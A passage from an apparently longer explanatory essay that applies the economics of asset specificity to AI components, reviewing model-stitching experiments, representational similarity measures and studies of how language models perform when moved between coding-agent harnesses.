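$$M m_k = t_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

If each $t_k$ is a vector that the receiver classifies as $k$, the stitched network gives the right answer regardless of what the clusters represent. The receiver's late layers add nothing, because the sender has already sorted the inputs into those clusters.

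A low penalty on a classification task therefore doesn't establish that two networks encode the same information. This may not matter much to somebody who only wants a working replacement, since the combined network does the task, but it may work only on that task and on data like the data used to train the stitch. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that task-loss matching is too lenient and direct matching too strict, and proposes training the stitch so that every layer from the cut to the second-to-last behaves as it does in the intact receiver.

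The large vision models provide some evidence that a stitch can be general. When Mai and colleagues trained one on 1.1 million assorted images to reproduce the receiver's final output, it did about as well on satellite photographs as a stitch trained on them (53.8% against 54.7% from DINOv2 to SigLIP 2), and slightly better on animal species than a stitch trained on those. A stitch that worked only for particular classes would not have transferred this well.

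### Language models

Language models are a harder test. They assign a probability to each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so sorting the inputs into ten clusters is not enough. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined small and large models from the same family with an affine map between their residual streams. They cut the Pythia and GPT-2 models near the middle and the Gemma-2 models about three quarters of the way up. The table gives the average loss in predicting the next token, with percentages relative to the model that supplied each stitched model's late layers.

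| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9%) |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8%) |

The repair was only partial, and the percentages understate the damage because the loss is a logarithm. When the 2-billion-weight Gemma model was stitched into the 9-billion one, perplexity rose from about 11 to about 27. All six stitched models were also worse than both of the models they came from. In the image experiments, better early layers had improved a weaker network, but here the larger Gemma model's early layers made the smaller model worse than it was with its own.

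Chen and colleagues trained their stitches to reproduce the receiver's activations, with an added loss term that encouraged the upward and downward maps to be inverses of each other. They did not train the stitches on the task, because that would have meant sending gradients through half of each model. The losses in the table are therefore probably higher than the best affine stitch would give. Mai and colleagues found with the vision models that a small mismatch at the cut can grow as it passes through the frozen layers above, and something similar may have happened here.

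Chen and colleagues mapped the smaller Gemma model's activations into the larger model's space and back, then let the smaller model finish the calculation. Its loss was 2.53, compared with 2.52 normally. This suggests that the translated activations still contain almost everything the smaller model's late layers need. The larger model's late layers may use something that the smaller model never computes, or they may be more sensitive to small errors.

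They also used the stitches to move sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, so that researchers can study what the model represents. Training one can take a lot of computation. The autoencoder reads from and writes to the residual stream through linear maps, so the stitch can convert its weights directly. If $P_{\downarrow}$ maps the large model's activations to the small one's and $W_e$ is the autoencoder's first matrix, the new first matrix is $P_{\downarrow}W_e$.

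An autoencoder moved from a small model to a large one performed clearly worse than one trained for the large model. But using it as a starting point for further training saved 30 to 50% of the computing needed to explain around 90% of the variance in the larger Pythia model's activations, even after counting the computing used for the stitch. The alternative was to train a new autoencoder from scratch, so the old one was still worth roughly a third to a half of the computing needed to replace it. For small autoencoders, the stitch could use as much computing as the transfer saved.

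The models in each of these pairs share a design and training data. In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) joined models from different families. One was a version of Pythia, a transformer, which refers back to every earlier token. The other was RWKV, a recurrent network, which condenses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory. The researchers chose a favourable pair, with the same number of layers, the same width and the same way of dividing text into tokens. Their nonlinear adapter had 268.5 million weights, which is large for a stitch but only 1.9% of the two models' combined size. They trained it to bring the two models' activations into a shared space, not on any task.

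On a set of school science questions, where guessing gives about 25%, Pythia alone scored 65.3% and RWKV alone 61.8%. The first five layers of Pythia followed by the last 27 of RWKV scored 62.2%. The opposite combination scored 59.6%, and this fell to 48.6% when RWKV supplied the first 17 layers. In all 16 comparisons, on two sets of questions, the stitched models did worse than Pythia. The adapter's own inaccuracy caused part of that loss. When Kotama and colleagues passed Pythia's activations through the adapter and back into Pythia after five layers, its score fell to 62.2%, which suggests that the adapter accounts for perhaps half of the loss at this cut.

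The stitched models were much worse on text unlike the adapter's training data. The adapter was trained on only about 232,000 tokens, all from a collection of instructions and responses. On similar text, the better combination had a perplexity of 3.9, close to RWKV's 3.4. On Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 45, compared with 11 for RWKV and 16 for Pythia. An affine map fitted to Wikipedia text reduced it to 22. So the adapter's narrow training caused part of the problem, but on this evidence not all of it.

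### Similarity scores

A cheaper way to compare two networks is to compute a similarity score from their activations, without joining them. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call this representational similarity, as opposed to functional similarity, which concerns outputs. The most common score is linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. If $X$ and $Y$ contain the two networks' activations for the same inputs, one input per row, with the mean of each column subtracted, then

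$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in both networks. If one network puts zebras close to horses and far from fish, the other must do so too.

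Rotating all the activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, does not affect CKA. Stretching some directions more than others does. The linear networks A and B from the previous section, which compute exactly the same function, provide a small example. B's hidden values are A's multiplied by $R$. If the two inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert R \rVert_F^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert RR^{\top} \rVert_F} = \frac{7}{\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{47}} \approx 0.72$$

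although the stitch $R$ repairs the swap perfectly. In larger representations, the gap can be much wider. Take 512 uncorrelated numbers with equal variance, and multiply one of them by 100. CKA between the old list and the new one is about 0.05, yet a stitch only has to divide that number by 100 to restore the original.

Two networks can have a low CKA score and still be easy to stitch, because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not the later layers use them. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding a thousand random numbers to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitch can ignore them. In one of their comparisons between supervised and self-supervised networks, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself and trained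 the stitch to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed.

The language models from different families are a more extreme case. Kotama and colleagues measured an average CKA of 0.05 between corresponding layers of RWKV and Pythia. A linear map from one to the other explained 87% of the variance on the data used to fit it, a figure inflated by overfitting because the map is so large, and roughly half on new data. CKA alone would have suggested that the two models had almost nothing in common.

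A high CKA score is more informative when the parts are joined by a stitch. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives an upper bound on a stitched model's error from kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. Without a stitch, even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a direct swap will work, because rotating a layer's activations leaves CKA at 1 but can ruin the swap.

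### Are networks becoming more alike?

Much of the recent work with similarity scores concerns the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge toward a shared statistical representation of the world, even when they differ in design, training data, or whether they process images or text. The main evidence is that similarity scores between models rise as the models get better. If the hypothesis is right, one might hope that adapters will become simpler and components easier to exchange as AI improves. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and says the only open question is what the models are converging to.

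Others doubt the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise just because networks get wider or deeper. To correct for this, they shuffled the inputs so that the rows of the two networks' activations no longer matched, and used the resulting scores as a baseline. After the correction, most of the convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared. Larger models still increasingly agreed on which inputs were closest to a given input, but not on how far away they were.

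Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that applying the correction to this maximum can remove a real trend, and they regard global convergence as an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found an average CKA of 0.864 before any training and 0.612 afterwards. Much of the similarity between trained models may therefore come from their common design, and training may even make them less alike.

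*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that models that agree need not represent the same reality, since they could have learned the same spurious correlations. This objection matters less for exchanging components than for the hypothesis, because two networks that make the same mistakes can still have compatible parts.

Neither side's measurements determine how easy stitching will be. Agreement about neighbours is not enough for a linear stitch. For example, rolling up a flat sheet of paper keeps nearby points close together, but no linear map can flatten it again. A linear stitch can also work when the global score is low, as in the example of the stretched list of 512 numbers. Finding out whether components become easier to exchange as models improve would require measuring stitching penalties for models of increasing size. Chen and colleagues tested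 only three families, which is too few to show a trend, and their largest pair had the biggest increase in loss with one model first and the smallest with the other first.

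## Does a drop in performance after a swap count as asset specificity?

Stitching experiments measure lost accuracy, but asset specificity is a loss of value, so a drop in performance after a swap counts as asset specificity only to the extent that nobody can repair it cheaply.

*Asset Specificity* (Snyder, 2024) describes the iPhone's connector plug as a specific asset because Android phones use different plugs. The plug doesn't fit an Android phone at all, but if a five-dollar converter makes it fit, the value lost is only about five dollars.

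### Quasi-rent on a printing press

Klein and colleagues illustrated quasi-rent with a printing press. Its owner, A, prints for publisher B at $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and its purchase price, spread over its working life, comes to another $4,000, so A breaks even. If A moved the press elsewhere, it would be worth the equivalent of $1,000 a day. A second publisher, C, would pay at most $3,500 a day for the same service. They calculated two sums:

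$$\text{quasi-rent} = 5{,}500 - 1{,}500 - 1{,}000 = 3{,}000$$

$$\text{appropriable part} = 5{,}500 - 3{,}500 = 2{,}000$$

The first sum is what A gains by printing for B rather than taking the press away. The second is how much B could capture by going back on the agreement, since B can push the price down to just over $3,500 before A would do better to print for C. At that price, A recovers only about $2,000 of the $4,000 that the press costs each day. Without C, B could push the price down to $2,500, and the whole $3,000 would be at risk. If printing for C counts as the next best use, the quasi-rent is the smaller sum, and this is the sense of quasi-rent that matters for AI components.

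Klein and colleagues distinguish quasi-rent from monopoly rent, which an owner earns because competitors can't enter the market. A press can earn a quasi-rent even if anyone can build another one, because the press is expensive to move once A has installed it. An asset earns a monopoly rent but no quasi-rent if competitors are shut out and the asset can move between customers at no cost. A laboratory with the only good image encoder could charge a lot for it, but if the encoder worked equally well with every customer's classifier, the high price would reflect scarcity rather than specificity.

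### The same calculation for an AI component

For a component $c$ with a present partner $p$, the equivalent of the appropriable part is

$$S = V(c,p) - \max_{q,\,r}\,\bigl[V(c,q,r) - K(q,r)\bigr]$$

Here $V(c,p)$ is the component's value with its present partner, $q$ is any other partner, and $r$ is any way of making the component work with $q$, from plugging it in unchanged to retraining it. $V(c,q,r)$ is the component's value with $q$ after $r$, and $K(q,r)$ is the cost of $r$. The maximum selects the best alternative. All values are in money, net of running costs and the ordinary price of the partner. The formula omits what the owner has already spent on fitting $c$ to $p$, because that money is gone whether or not the owner changes partners.

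Take the animal encoder and its classifier, with invented numbers. The pair is worth 100. If the owner connects the encoder directly to another company's classifier, the new pair is worth 5. With an adapter that costs 3, it is worth 92, or 89 after paying for the adapter. So

$$S = 100 - \max(5,\ 92 - 3) = 11$$

The encoder's specificity is therefore 11, of which 8 is a lasting loss of quality and 3 is the cost of the repair. Measured by the direct swap alone, it would have been 95. If other partners compete to use the encoder, its present partner could push the owner's return down to about 89, but not to 5, before the owner would leave.

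The result depends on the adapter's cost and quality. The next table also uses invented numbers. In every row, the original pair is worth 100 and a direct swap yields 5.

| Best available adapter | Cost | Value with adapter | Best net value elsewhere | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and good | 3 | 92 | 89 | 11 |
| Cheap and perfect | 3 | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| Expensive and good | 40 | 92 | 52 | 48 |
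| Cheap and poor | 3 | 40 | 37 | 63 |
| Too expensive to be worth building | 90 | 92 | 5 (direct swap) | 95 |
| Cheap, with a better partner | 3 | 108 | 105 | −5 |

The drop after a direct swap equals the specificity only when no adapter is worth building. In the last row the specificity is negative, so the encoder would be more valuable in another system. Something similar happened in the stitching experiments when an image classifier improved after receiving another network's early layers. Image classifiers trained on similar data probably belong near the top of the table, and language models may belong further down because stitching has so far recovered less of their performance.

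A measured stitching penalty isn't enough to place a component in the table. It shows how much quality is lost with one kind of adapter, but it leaves out the adapter's cost and measures the loss in accuracy or prediction error rather than money. An app that sorts holiday photographs might lose hardly any customers if its accuracy fell by eight percentage points, but a company whose customers all buy the most accurate system available might lose all of them if its accuracy fell by one.

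Specificity also depends on how long the component will stay in use, because an adapter is a one-time expense. Suppose the values in the table are for one year. With the adapter that costs 40, specificity is 48, nearly half of what the original pair is worth that year. Over four years, the original pair is worth 400, and the alternative is worth 4 × 92 − 40 = 328. Specificity is then 72, or 18% of the original pair's value. A component that will be obsolete in a few months is therefore more specific, relative to its value, than one that will last for years, even if the same adapter fits both.

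The classifier's owner has to calculate specificity separately. If it can buy another encoder and an adapter and end up with 95, its investment has a specificity of only 5, compared with 11 for the encoder. Either side could threaten to leave, but the encoder's owner would lose more.

### Which kind of specificity is it?

In his Nobel lecture, Williamson named physical, human, site, dedicated, brand-name and temporal specificity. These kinds bring different hazards, so it matters which one a co-adapted component resembles.

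Co-adaptation is probably closest to human specificity, because both can build up during the relationship. The Mustang die is specific from the outset, while the clerk's knowledge of one firm's filing system becomes specific as the contract runs. Similarly, a general-purpose encoder may suit many classifiers equally well at first, then fit one of them better and the others worse as joint training continues. A company that could choose among several encoders at the start may later find that only one fits without further work.

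However, a company can't buy an employee's skill outright. Klein and colleagues note that a firm that owns a machine is still exposed if it relies on one employee's special ability to maintain it. Weights are more like the die, because a company can own them. A component can therefore be bought and sold like a machine, even though it becomes specific the way a skill does. The engineers who know how to train the two components together are still human assets who can resign.

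Temporal specificity means that an asset's value depends on when it is available. Klein and colleagues observe that newspaper publishers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't. A newspaper has to be printed on time and near its readers, whereas a book publisher plans further ahead and can use a printer anywhere in the United States. Magazines fall in between. Similar presses can therefore differ greatly in specificity, depending on the customer.

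A component has temporal specificity if the system can't wait for a repair. Suppose the adapter in the first row of the table takes two months to build, and the encoder earns nothing in that time. The encoder's first year elsewhere is then worth about 74 instead of 89, and its specificity rises from 11 to about 26. An owner who builds the adapter in advance avoids this loss.

Site specificity seems a poor match, since anyone can send weights across the world in minutes. Two components that exchange large representations many times a second may have to run in the same data centre, but moving a copy there costs little. Klein and colleagues' example of a fixed site is a group of oil wells and refineries joined by one pipeline. The wells and refineries depend on the pipeline's owner, but how much the owner can demand from them depends partly on how much it would cost someone else to build a second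 pipeline. Similarly, a component's owner can't charge a partner much more than the cost of replacing the component, including the partner's losses during the wait.

A dedicated asset is capacity that a supplier adds for one large customer and that would stand idle if the customer left. Processors that a company buys to serve one partner could qualify, but other customers can usually use them, and the weights that run on them are not capacity. Brand-name capital is the value of a reputation. A partner with a well-known name may make a component easier to sell, but this has little to do with how the two components exchange representations.

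### Weights can be copied

The strongest objection to the analogy is that a company can copy weights at almost no cost. A toolmaker who cuts a block of steel into a Mustang die no longer has the uncut block, but a laboratory can train a copy of its encoder jointly with a partner's classifier and keep the original. If the partner leaves, the laboratory still has a general encoder that is as useful to others as it was before.

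Having the original adds another option to the maximum in the formula, so it can only lower the specificity or leave it unchanged. Suppose the laboratory can fit a fresh copy of the original to a new partner for 6 and get a pair worth 97. The net value is 91, which is more than the 89 from moving the co-adapted copy with an adapter, so specificity falls from 11 to 9.

Copying also complicates the idea of a next best use. On a given day the press prints for B or for C, so losing B makes room for C. The laboratory can supply both at once, so it would have received C's payment anyway, and that payment doesn't make up for losing B. For weights, it therefore makes more sense to calculate the specificity of the *investment* made for a particular partner, meaning how much of it the laboratory would have to spend again to serve somebody else equally well.

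That sum leaves out most of the cost of a general model. The money spent on training it is sunk, meaning that undoing the training would not recover it. But the model can earn income from many customers, so the investment is not specific to any of them. The specific investment is the later spending on one partner, which includes the joint training run, the data on how the two components behave together, and the engineers' work to connect, test and correct them.

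This later spending can be large, however, and the laboratory has to repeat it for each partner. Suppose joint training with a new partner costs 30 and again gives a pair worth 100. If a cheap adapter gives 92, the laboratory would use the adapter instead. But if the best adapter gives only 40, repeating the training is the better choice. It leaves 70 after the cost of training, so specificity is 30. Without a copy of the original, the laboratory would not have this option, and specificity would be 63, as in the table. Copying therefore limits specificity to roughly the cost of joint training with a new partner, but only if an equally good partner exists and agrees to take part.

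Some of the spending may also carry over. If 12 of the 30 paid for collecting and labelling photographs, the laboratory can reuse them, and a new partner would cost 18. Data that record one component's responses to the other are harder to reuse, because a new partner would respond differently. Researchers who moved sparse autoencoders between language models, for example, still needed at least half of the usual computing, though autoencoders are research tools, not commercial components.

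None of this helps a laboratory that isn't allowed to make or use copies. A contract might give the partner exclusive rights to the jointly trained weights, or forbid the laboratory to use the shared data with anyone else. Klein and colleagues describe a contract that made an asset specific. Tastee-Freez, an American ice-cream chain, required its franchisees to buy all the equipment for making soft ice cream except a patented feeder, which it rented to them for one dollar a month. Without the feeder, the rest of the equipment had much less resale value. Klein and colleagues believe this gave franchisees something to lose if they let quality slip. A laboratory could do something similar by selling weights but only renting out the adapter that makes them usable.

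Copying also creates a separate hazard, which Williamson (1991) discusses for know-how in *Strategizing, Economizing, and Economic Organization*. A company that grants franchises can require each franchisee to make investments that are useless outside the franchise, and can then discipline them by threatening to end the contract. That threat doesn't work on a licensee of know-how, who no longer needs the licensor after learning it. Williamson therefore predicted that a licensor who can't invest directly and has no other way to enforce the agreement will charge a single payment in advance instead of a continuing royalty. Similarly, a partner who receives a copy of a component's weights may keep using it after the contract ends, so a laboratory may hesitate to hand over even a component that works equally well with everyone. That would make the component hard to trade because of weak property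 rights, not asset specificity.

### Synergistic specificity

The management scholar Melissa Schilling used a similar term, synergistic specificity, for a different idea, the extra performance a system gains because its components are specific to one another. The term is part of Schilling's general theory of modular systems, proposed in 2000, which covers systems whose components people can separate and recombine. *Systems Architectures and Innovation* (Miraglia, 2014) summarises the theory as saying that systems can move towards more modularity or more integration, depending on the forces acting on them. Synergistic specificity is one of the forces towards integration.

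Synergistic specificity is a gain to the whole system while it is together. Asset specificity is a loss to the owner of one part when that part leaves. Both calculations start from the value of the jointly trained pair, but they subtract different things:

$$\text{synergistic specificity} = V(\text{trained together}) - V(\text{best standard parts})$$

$$\text{asset specificity} = V(\text{trained together}) - V(\text{this part, with its best alternative})$$

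Here "standard parts" are components that engineers trained separately to a common format. Both comparisons include the costs of building or adapting the parts. Either quantity can be larger than the other, as two invented systems show.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and classifier trained together | 100 | 100 |
| Best pair of standard parts | 70 | 98 |
| Encoder with another partner, after paying for the repair | 89 | 32 |
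| Synergistic specificity | 30 | 2 |
| Asset specificity | 11 | 68 |

In System 1, joint training produced a much better encoder, and most of the improvement remains when the encoder is moved. In System 2, joint training gave almost no gain over a common format, but it left the encoder with a code specific to that system, which takes a lot of work to translate. A locomotive built for an unusual track gauge is similar. It may pull no better than any other, but other railways can't use it without costly changes.

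A large drop after a swap could come from either system, so it doesn't show that joint training was worthwhile. The small linear networks A and B failed when they exchanged layers, although neither had gained anything from its particular coordinates. To measure synergistic specificity, researchers would have to compare the jointly trained system with the best one they could build from separately trained parts, rather than swap parts between two jointly trained systems.

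The gain from fit can also shrink over time. Apple designed the original Macintosh's hardware and software closely around each other so that a small, affordable computer could run a graphical operating system. As processors became faster, the Macintosh needed this close fit less, and in 2006 Apple completed a move to more standard parts by switching to Intel processors. The gain could shrink in a similar way for AI components if extra computing power made up for a looser fit.

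A component's asset specificity can change even if the component does not. Schilling defines modularity partly in terms of the "rules" by which a system allows people to mix and match its components, and Miraglia criticises the definition for not specifying those rules. Miraglia adds that what people can separate and recombine changes as scientific knowledge advances. For example, Mai and colleagues' improved way of training a stitch made two vision models easier to combine without changing either model's own layers.

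Miraglia also argues that a system can be both modular and integrated, contrary to the usual assumption that it becomes less modular to exactly the extent that it becomes more integrated. System 1 would be an example, because its parts gain a great deal from working together but are easy to separate.

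## How closely are language models tied to the software they were trained with?

Programmers often move a language model from one harness to another, but outside research, people rarely stitch the layers of one network to those of another. A harness (called a scaffold in some papers) is the set of prompts, tools and control software through which a language model acts. The model and harness often come from different companies. Broadly trained models usually lose little performance when moved to a new harness, but a model fine-tuned inside a single harness can lose most of what it gained from fine-tuning.

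### How a model picks up a harness's habits

A language model only produces text. When someone asks it to fix a bug, the harness sends it the request with a list of tools, each with a name and an input format. The model writes a call to one of the tools, and the harness runs it and sends back the result as text. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the harness ends the run, for example because the model has reached its step limit.

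Developers train models inside this loop in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect records of successful attempts, called trajectories, and train the model to reproduce them step by step. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the steps of the successful ones more likely. For example, a harness might have a tool called `edit` that replaces text. A model that writes `replace` instead gets an error message, so the successful attempts all contain `edit`. Training makes the model more likely to use that name as well as more likely to find the bug, and the training objective doesn't separate the two. The model can learn how long to look around before changing anything, what to do after an error, and when to stop in the same way.

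Gradient training changes only the model, but engineers also revise the harness to suit the model, so each can come to depend on the other. *The Harness Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post about coding agents, reports that engineers had written code to clear and rebuild the text that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was working from. The code was specific to a weakness of that model and became useless overhead with Claude Opus 4.6.

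The same post summarises Nicolas Bustamante's essay "Model-Harness Fit" (2026), which makes the strongest claim about this dependence. Bustamante argues that models are not portable between harnesses because post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on text) builds a harness's formats into the model. OpenAI's harness, Codex, edits files with patches, which list the lines to remove and add, while Anthropic's Claude Code replaces one string with another. A model trained for Codex also writes a tag whenever it uses a stored memory, and Codex counts these tags to decide which memories to keep. Claude Code would leave the tag in the answer shown to the user and would not count it. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) likewise objects that the large laboratories make their models less general by training their harness designs into them.

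These examples make it plausible that models learn habits from the harness they were trained with, but they don't show how much worse a model performs when it has to break one. A model that prefers patches may do nearly as well with string replacement if the prompt explains it.

### A better harness or a better fit?

Suppose a model completes 60% of its tasks in one harness and 45% in another. The second harness may be worse, so every model would lose about 15 percentage points in it. Or it may suit other models but not this one. The model is specific to the first harness only in the latter case.

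Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, separate these effects with an interaction residual. If $Q_{mh}$ is the score of model $m$ in harness $h$, the residual is

$$I_{mh} = Q_{mh} - \bar{Q}_{m} - \bar{Q}_{h} + \bar{Q}$$

where $\bar{Q}_m$ is the model's mean over all the harnesses, $\bar{Q}_h$ is the harness's mean over all the models, and $\bar{Q}$ is the mean of all the scores. It is what remains of a score after allowing for how good the model and the harness are in general.

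Take two invented models, A from the developer of harness X and B from the developer of harness Y:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Model mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 64 | 62 |
| Model B | 40 | 56 | 48 |
| Harness mean | 50 | 60 | 55 |

$$I_{AX} = 60 - 62 - 50 + 55 = 3$$

A fits X better than B does, although A's scores alone don't show this because both models do better in Y. Moving from X to Y raises scores by 10 points on average, but A gains only 4 while B gains 16. In a two-by-two table all four residuals have the same size, here +3 for each model in its own developer's harness and −3 in the other. A's owner might still move it to Y for its general quality. But that quality is available to every model, and Y's supplier can charge everyone for it, so only the residual measures how closely a particular model is tied to a particular harness.

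The residual depends on which models and harnesses are in the table, and it doesn't show why a pair fits. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In OpenHands, an open-source harness, Claude completed 57.1% and GPT 49.2%. In PI, another harness, Claude completed 30.2% and GPT 60.3%. The four residuals in this two-by-two table are each about 9.5 points in size, which is a strong fit, yet neither harness comes from Anthropic or OpenAI. One difference between the harnesses is that PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the whole run. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own time limits. A general habit like this can produce a fit without any training in that harness. Researchers have to vary the training to find out whether joint training produces a fit.

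### Moving finished models between harnesses

Scores also vary between identical runs, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore compared the score changes from swapping harnesses with those from rerunning the same model in the same harness. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode (an open-source product with a similar range of tools) and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. For each one, the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.

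On the 45 hardest tasks, no harness led overall. Each scored highest with two of the models, and with the seventh model Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied. Switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as rerunning them with the same model and harness, while switching models changed 26%. After a harness switch, a model also edited about the same files as it did in a repeated run.

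Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 easier tasks. The table shows the percentage of these tasks they completed. Where Liu and Han repeated a run, it shows the average of the two.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.1 | 83.4 | 78.2 | 69.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1 | 81.8 | 79.3 | 70.9 |
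| OpenCode | 93.4 | 83.6 | 70.1 | 66.6 |

The largest exception is Qwen3.8-27B, which did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The likely cause is that Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a response reaches its maximum length, and OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 of this model's attempts ended at that limit, and all but one of them failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The other large exception is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent over two runs of the 45 hard tasks. On the larger set, its scores in those two harnesses were less than 2 points apart.

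Claude Opus 5.5 is the most interesting case because Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code. It scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other harnesses, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Not all of this lead reflects a fit between model and harness. Across the four models in the table, Claude Code was about 1 point above the average harness, mostly because OpenCode did badly with the two Qwen models. Claude Opus 5.5's residual in Claude Code is therefore close to zero, or about 1 point if OpenCode is left out.

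Liu and Han also tested some of the habits that Bustamante describes. Inside Claude Code, they removed the file-editing tools, then the command line, and then replaced the whole harness with a release from a year earlier. Each time, the earlier model Claude Opus 5 came within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks. The model could evidently manage without whatever edit format it had learned. With so few tasks, though, the test would detect even a 13-point difference only about half the time.

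Two other comparisons found much larger differences. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) tested three models, each small enough to run on a single processor, in six harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 63 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in AutoCodeRover, a difference of 44 points. The three models averaged 53 tasks in OpenHands and about 25 in AutoCodeRover, so about 28 of the 44 points arose because AutoCodeRover was worse for these models in general, and the other 16 or so reflect fit. AutoCodeRover moves the model through set phases of searching and repairing, and Zhao and colleagues left out the phase that checks whether a repair broke anything else.

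The remaining fit was considerable. In a harness called SWE-agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 22 tasks (a residual of about −17), and another small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, completed 51 (about +15). The third model, Devstral Small, is a direct test of co-adaptation because its developers worked with the makers of OpenHands. It did best in OpenHands, completing 54 tasks with a residual of about +7. This would be expected if joint development had produced a fit, although Qwen3-Coder-Next also had a residual of +5 in that harness.

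Yao and colleagues ran a broader study, with ten models, seven harnesses, and 274 general office and programming tasks, each attempted once. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness was between 5.0 and 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B it was 39.2 points, and the model's residual in a harness called Goose is about −24. Judging by their records, this is probably because Goose lets models read text files through the command line, but Qwen3.8-27B kept calling `read` or `read_file`, which Goose does not have. Other models switched to the command line. This looks very much like behavior learned in training, but nobody has reported which harnesses Qwen3.8-27B was trained in.

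The three GPT-5.6 models from OpenAI show little sign of a tie to Codex on these tasks. Their residuals in Codex, calculated from Yao and colleagues' scores, are between −1.4 and −2.1 points, so they did slightly worse than expected in their own developer's harness. Without Qwen3.8-27B, whose very low scores distort the averages, the residuals shrink to between −0.4 and −1.1. But on 26 further tasks involving images or other media, the same models had residuals of +7 to +13 in Codex. That could be a real fit, but 26 tasks with one attempt each are too few for confidence, and part of the effect arises because two other models did very badly in Codex.

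### Do models do best in their developers' own harnesses?

If joint development ties models closely to harnesses, a model should usually do best in its developer's own harness. The evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but scored 7.9 points higher in OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.2 to 4.8 points higher in another harness than in Codex on all three benchmarks, and that harness was PI on two of them. In Liu and Han's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained nothing from DeepSeek's own harness, completing 21 of the 45 hard tasks there and 19 to 23 in others. However, Yao and colleagues mention that proprietary models did best in their developers' own systems on another benchmark, AgencyBench.

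*The Harness Hypothesis* argues for developing model and harness together, but one of its main figures is evidence against this. When the security company Endor Labs tested GPT-5.5 on producing working code, the model scored 61.5% in Codex and 87.2% in the harness of Cursor, a separate company. Claude Opus 4.7 also did better in Cursor on this test, scoring 91.1%, compared with 87.2% in Claude Code (Tunguz, 2026). Cursor keeps separate prompts and tools for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which suggests that an outside company can achieve a good fit by adapting its harness to each model.

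Li and colleagues ran Claude Code only with Claude and Codex only with GPT, so their scores can't be used to calculate a residual for either pair. They ran DeepSeek's harness with all five of their models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's residuals in that harness, calculated over the four harnesses that every model used, were about −3, −2 and +3 points on the three benchmarks, which is no consistent sign of a tie. If Claude or GPT scores better in another harness, that harness may just be better for every model, as in the invented example of models A and B. The raw scores are still encouraging for someone deciding whether they can use a model without its developer's harness.

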